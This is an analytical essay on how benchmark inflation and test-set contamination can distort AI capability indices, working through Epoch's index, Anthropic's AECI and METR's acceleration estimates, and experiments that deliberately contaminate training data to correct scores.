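Averaging gains across benchmarks reduces noise. If a researcher sorts benchmarks into groups beforehand and assumes only that average inflation in each group doesn't fall, the smallest group average gain is a ceiling on genuine growth. This assumption is weaker than the original one, since it allows inflation to fall on some benchmarks in a group. Measuring over longer periods also reduces noise. The standard error of a yearly gain calculated from two scores drops from 0.63 when they are one year apart to 0.16 when they are four years apart.

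More data doesn't help when a benchmark tests a skill that stagnated. Suppose nine benchmarks rise by 0.5 a year and a tenth, on understanding images, rises by 0.1 because developers neglected that skill. The ceiling of 0.1 is correct for image understanding but far too low for capability in general. A neglected skill has the same effect in the formula as falling inflation, so the first assumption is false even though nothing is wrong with the scores. The researcher can calculate a separate ceiling for each skill, but from fewer benchmarks.

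Wrong reference answers have a similar effect near the top of a benchmark's range. If 5% of the answers are wrong, strong AI models stall at around 95% and the gain shrinks to nothing. Researchers should leave out benchmarks on which the best models have little room left to improve, but they need to choose the cutoff before they see the gains. Otherwise they could raise the ceiling by dropping whichever benchmarks gave the lowest one.

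### How much inflation would overturn a finding

A particular value of k is hard to defend, so a researcher can instead calculate how much inflation would overturn a published finding and let readers judge whether that much is plausible.

Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability grows by 0.55 units a year. A fit without inflation terms roughly averages the gains across benchmarks, so true growth would be half that rate if inflation rose by an average of 0.275 units a year. After three years of such inflation, an AI model whose true capability corresponds to 50% on a typical benchmark with slope 1 would score 70%. If only half of the benchmarks were inflating, they would need to inflate by 0.55 units a year to produce that average, and the same model would score 84% on them.

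Gaps of the smaller size have occurred. Haimes and colleagues found that some AI models scored up to 16 points higher on TruthfulQA than on a private counterpart. But that was one benchmark at one time. To halve the growth rate, inflation would have to reach this size on the average benchmark within about three years, then build up again on replacement benchmarks. If inflation affects every developer equally, the longer lag of open-weight models on private benchmarks implied inflation of 0.24 a year, close to the required amount. Halving the measured rate would therefore take a lot of inflation, but not an unprecedented amount. Removing all growth would take twice as much.

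### The 2024 acceleration

Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of frontier models and estimated from the data the date where the lines meet, around April 2024. Frontier growth rises there from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below 2, their threshold for counting a bend as an acceleration.

Chance alone could produce a bend like this. On artificial data, the method usually detected a real doubling within two to three months under moderate noise. But in data without any acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. The paper recommends using the method only to flag cases for further investigation. As evidence of a real change, the paper cites a separate series on the length of tasks AI models can complete, whose doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024. That series also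 comes from test scores, so it doesn't rule out inflation.

If the bend is real, steady inflation cannot have caused it, because steady inflation adds the same amount to the growth rates before and after the break. Only a change in the rate of inflation could create a false acceleration. To explain the whole bend, that rate would need to have risen by 0.689 − 0.352 = 0.337 units per year. If there was no inflation before the break, almost half of the measured growth since then would be inflation. By the release of GPT-5, 16 months after the break, the extra inflation would have reached 0.45 units, enough to raise a score that should be 50% to 61%.

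Limiting how much the trend in inflation could have changed, as Rambachan and Roth do for trends in economics, gives a range for the change in the rate of genuine growth. If inflation's yearly rise changed by no more than 0.1 units, genuine growth sped up by between 0.237 and 0.437 units a year. If inflation also never fell, the later rate of genuine growth was at least 1.67 times the earlier one.

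Reasoning models could plausibly have changed inflation, because developers train them on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and many benchmarks contain the same kind of problem. Ho and colleagues found that all the models advancing the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models. However, the bend they found comes about five months before the first of these models, which makes it harder to attribute to reasoning models, whether through real skill or through practice. The estimation method can also create a bend while inflation stays steady on every public benchmark, as the median did in the earlier table once most of the benchmarks had become public.

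### Anthropic's index

These calculations matter in practice because Anthropic uses the same method to watch for dangerous acceleration. It introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model. The AECI draws on about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. Relatively few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

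Anthropic splits the trend of its own frontier models at one of three earlier releases and divides the later slope by the earlier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the card, lists the slopes in index points per year. The last column shows how much the yearly rise in benchmark inflation would have to increase to explain the whole change in slope.

| Split at | Before | After | Ratio | Jump in inflation needed |
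|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 51.7 |

The required jumps are large compared with the AECI's earlier total rise of about 15 points a year. A small surplus in one model's scores can still produce such a steep slope, because the period after each split is short, only two months in the last row. A surplus growing at 51.7 points a year reaches 8.6 points in two months. If an AECI point is about the same size as a point on Epoch AI's index, 8.6 points equal 0.36 units. On a benchmark with slope 1, an AI model whose capability warranted 50% would then need to score only 59% on average to produce the whole bend.

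Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty and doesn't discuss contamination in its account of the index. It gives four reasons why the bend does not show AI doubling the pace of research:

- Interviews with staff traced the gains to human research done without much help from AI.
- The slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, not what the model has contributed since.
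- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimates that this less than doubles overall progress.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions shrank when Anthropic followed them up.

All four concern the cause of the bend, not whether the scores overstate it. The interviews are still indirect evidence that capability rose, as are the previously unknown security flaws that Mythos Preview found in real software, but neither shows how much it rose.

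Internal benchmarks are less likely than public ones to leak onto the web, but the company that owns them also decides what to train on. Even if no test question enters the training data, a company that regularly tracks certain benchmarks will tend to favour training methods that raise its scores on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a possible sign of this from METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before release. The model did especially well on a constrained version of a contest in training a small language model quickly, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised training for similar tasks.

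In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on the AECI, with a 95% interval of 158.2 to 169.0, and that its improvement over its predecessors matched the pace from before Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore interprets the bend as a one-time jump that raised the trend line without making it steeper. A one-time rise in inflation, for example from a new kind of training material that resembled the benchmarks, would produce the same pattern in the index.

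METR came to a different view after spending eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are growing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. For the AECI itself, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a ratio of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

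The two views are closer than they seem, because a one-time jump can look like faster growth. If the AECI jumps by 8.6 points halfway through a year and otherwise keeps rising by 15.7 points a year, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year will have a slope of 28.6 points a year. That is 1.8 times the old pace, which is inside METR's interval, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump.

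Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower ratio of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capability, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Both explanations concern inflation terms. For example, if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, their inflation terms were negative, and part of the ratio of 1.9 comes from scores recovering from that understatement, not from growth in capability.

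The exact ratio matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one of the policy's thresholds requires progress to be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup to be plausibly attributable to AI. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it, but Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

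Steady inflation can make this kind of test miss a doubling in the growth rate, because it pulls the measured ratio of the later rate to the earlier one towards 1. If a tenth of the earlier measured growth was inflation, and inflation has continued at the same pace, a measured ratio of 1.9 means a genuine one of (1.9 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 2.0. Rising inflation can push the measured ratio above the genuine one. If there was no inflation before October 2025, and since then it has added half the earlier annual growth to the index each year, a measured ratio of 1.9 means a genuine one of 1.4. Both cases give the same measured ratio, so distinguishing them requires evidence beyond the index.

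### Contaminating AI models on purpose

Some researchers avoid assumptions about leaks by creating the leaks themselves. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of AI models with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Both models in a pair were trained on the same 500 billion tokens, or pieces of text, but one was also trained on questions from five benchmarks. Each question appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The uncontaminated model's score shows what the contaminated model would have scored without the leak.

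The researchers then drew test sets of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated, and measured how far the uncorrected score was from the clean one. These are the typical errors on MMLU:

| Contaminated questions | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |
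| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 points | 15.4 points |

An error of 13.1 points would turn a clean score of 50% into 63%, a difference of 0.54 on the logit scale, or about a year of frontier growth at slope 1. Which questions leak matters as much as how often they leak. Leaking easy questions hardly changes the score, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. When hard questions making up 30% of the test leaked, the error was 29.2 points, so the model must have gone from failing nearly all of them to answering nearly all of them correctly.

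To make the corrections in the last column, Wei and colleagues estimate how likely the model is to have memorised each question, based on how readily it predicts the question's text. They also use a second AI model to predict whether the first would have answered correctly without the leak, and give this prediction more weight when memorisation is more likely. The correction works well for random leaks of 16 or more copies. It makes the scores less accurate when only easy questions have leaked, and removes only about half of the error when hard ones have.

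One proposal is for developers to plant, or "spike", a few test questions in their training data at known rates. Developers can then see how the memorisation estimate behaves on text the model has definitely seen, and ten questions were enough to calibrate the estimate. Planted Wikipedia passages often worked almost as well, so a developer could correct scores on benchmarks that didn't exist during training.

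*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied tests where the model writes out a solution instead of choosing one. The researchers trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped close to the maximum. The advantage vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. It shrank when the models had to write long solutions or chose their words more randomly.

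### From small models to the frontier

Small models may not be a good guide to how leaks affect frontier models, because the two differ in ways that have opposite effects. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gain more from the same number of copies of the test set, and frontier models are far larger than theirs. But they also found that training on more fresh text diluted the effect, and frontier models train on far more text. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of their largest model's training data. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, the same share would take about 145,000 copies.

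The share of the data cannot be all that matters, though. Sixteen copies are a tiny fraction of 500 billion tokens, yet they distorted the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores by 6.4 points. Multiple-choice answers are also easier to memorise than worked solutions, which may explain part of the difference. Newer benchmarks that require long solutions or many steps on a computer are probably less vulnerable to verbatim leaks than MMLU was.

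Both experiments used exact copies. Real training data also contains paraphrases and similar problems, and training on these can improve a model's answers to questions it has never seen, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with MuSR. Wei and colleagues deliberately count this improvement as genuine generalisation, so their correction would leave it in the score.

The experiments also measure the level of inflation, while the growth rate depends on how fast inflation rises. Converting one to the other requires knowing how long benchmarks stay in use. Suppose inflation on a typical benchmark starts at zero and reaches 0.54 units, the effect of heavy random contamination on a score of 50%, by the time researchers replace the benchmark. If benchmarks last three years, inflation rises by an average of 0.18 units a year, about a third of the annual growth that Ho and colleagues measured. If they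 last one year, it rises by 0.54 units, nearly all of that growth. Replacing benchmarks more often therefore protects the growth estimate only if the new benchmarks have less time to leak and so end up with less inflation.

A developer could measure the rise due to memorisation directly by planting questions in the training data of each new generation and comparing the corrections. The companies whose scores are in question would have to cooperate. Some may be willing, since the makers of the open model Apertus have already planted text in their training data to study memorisation.
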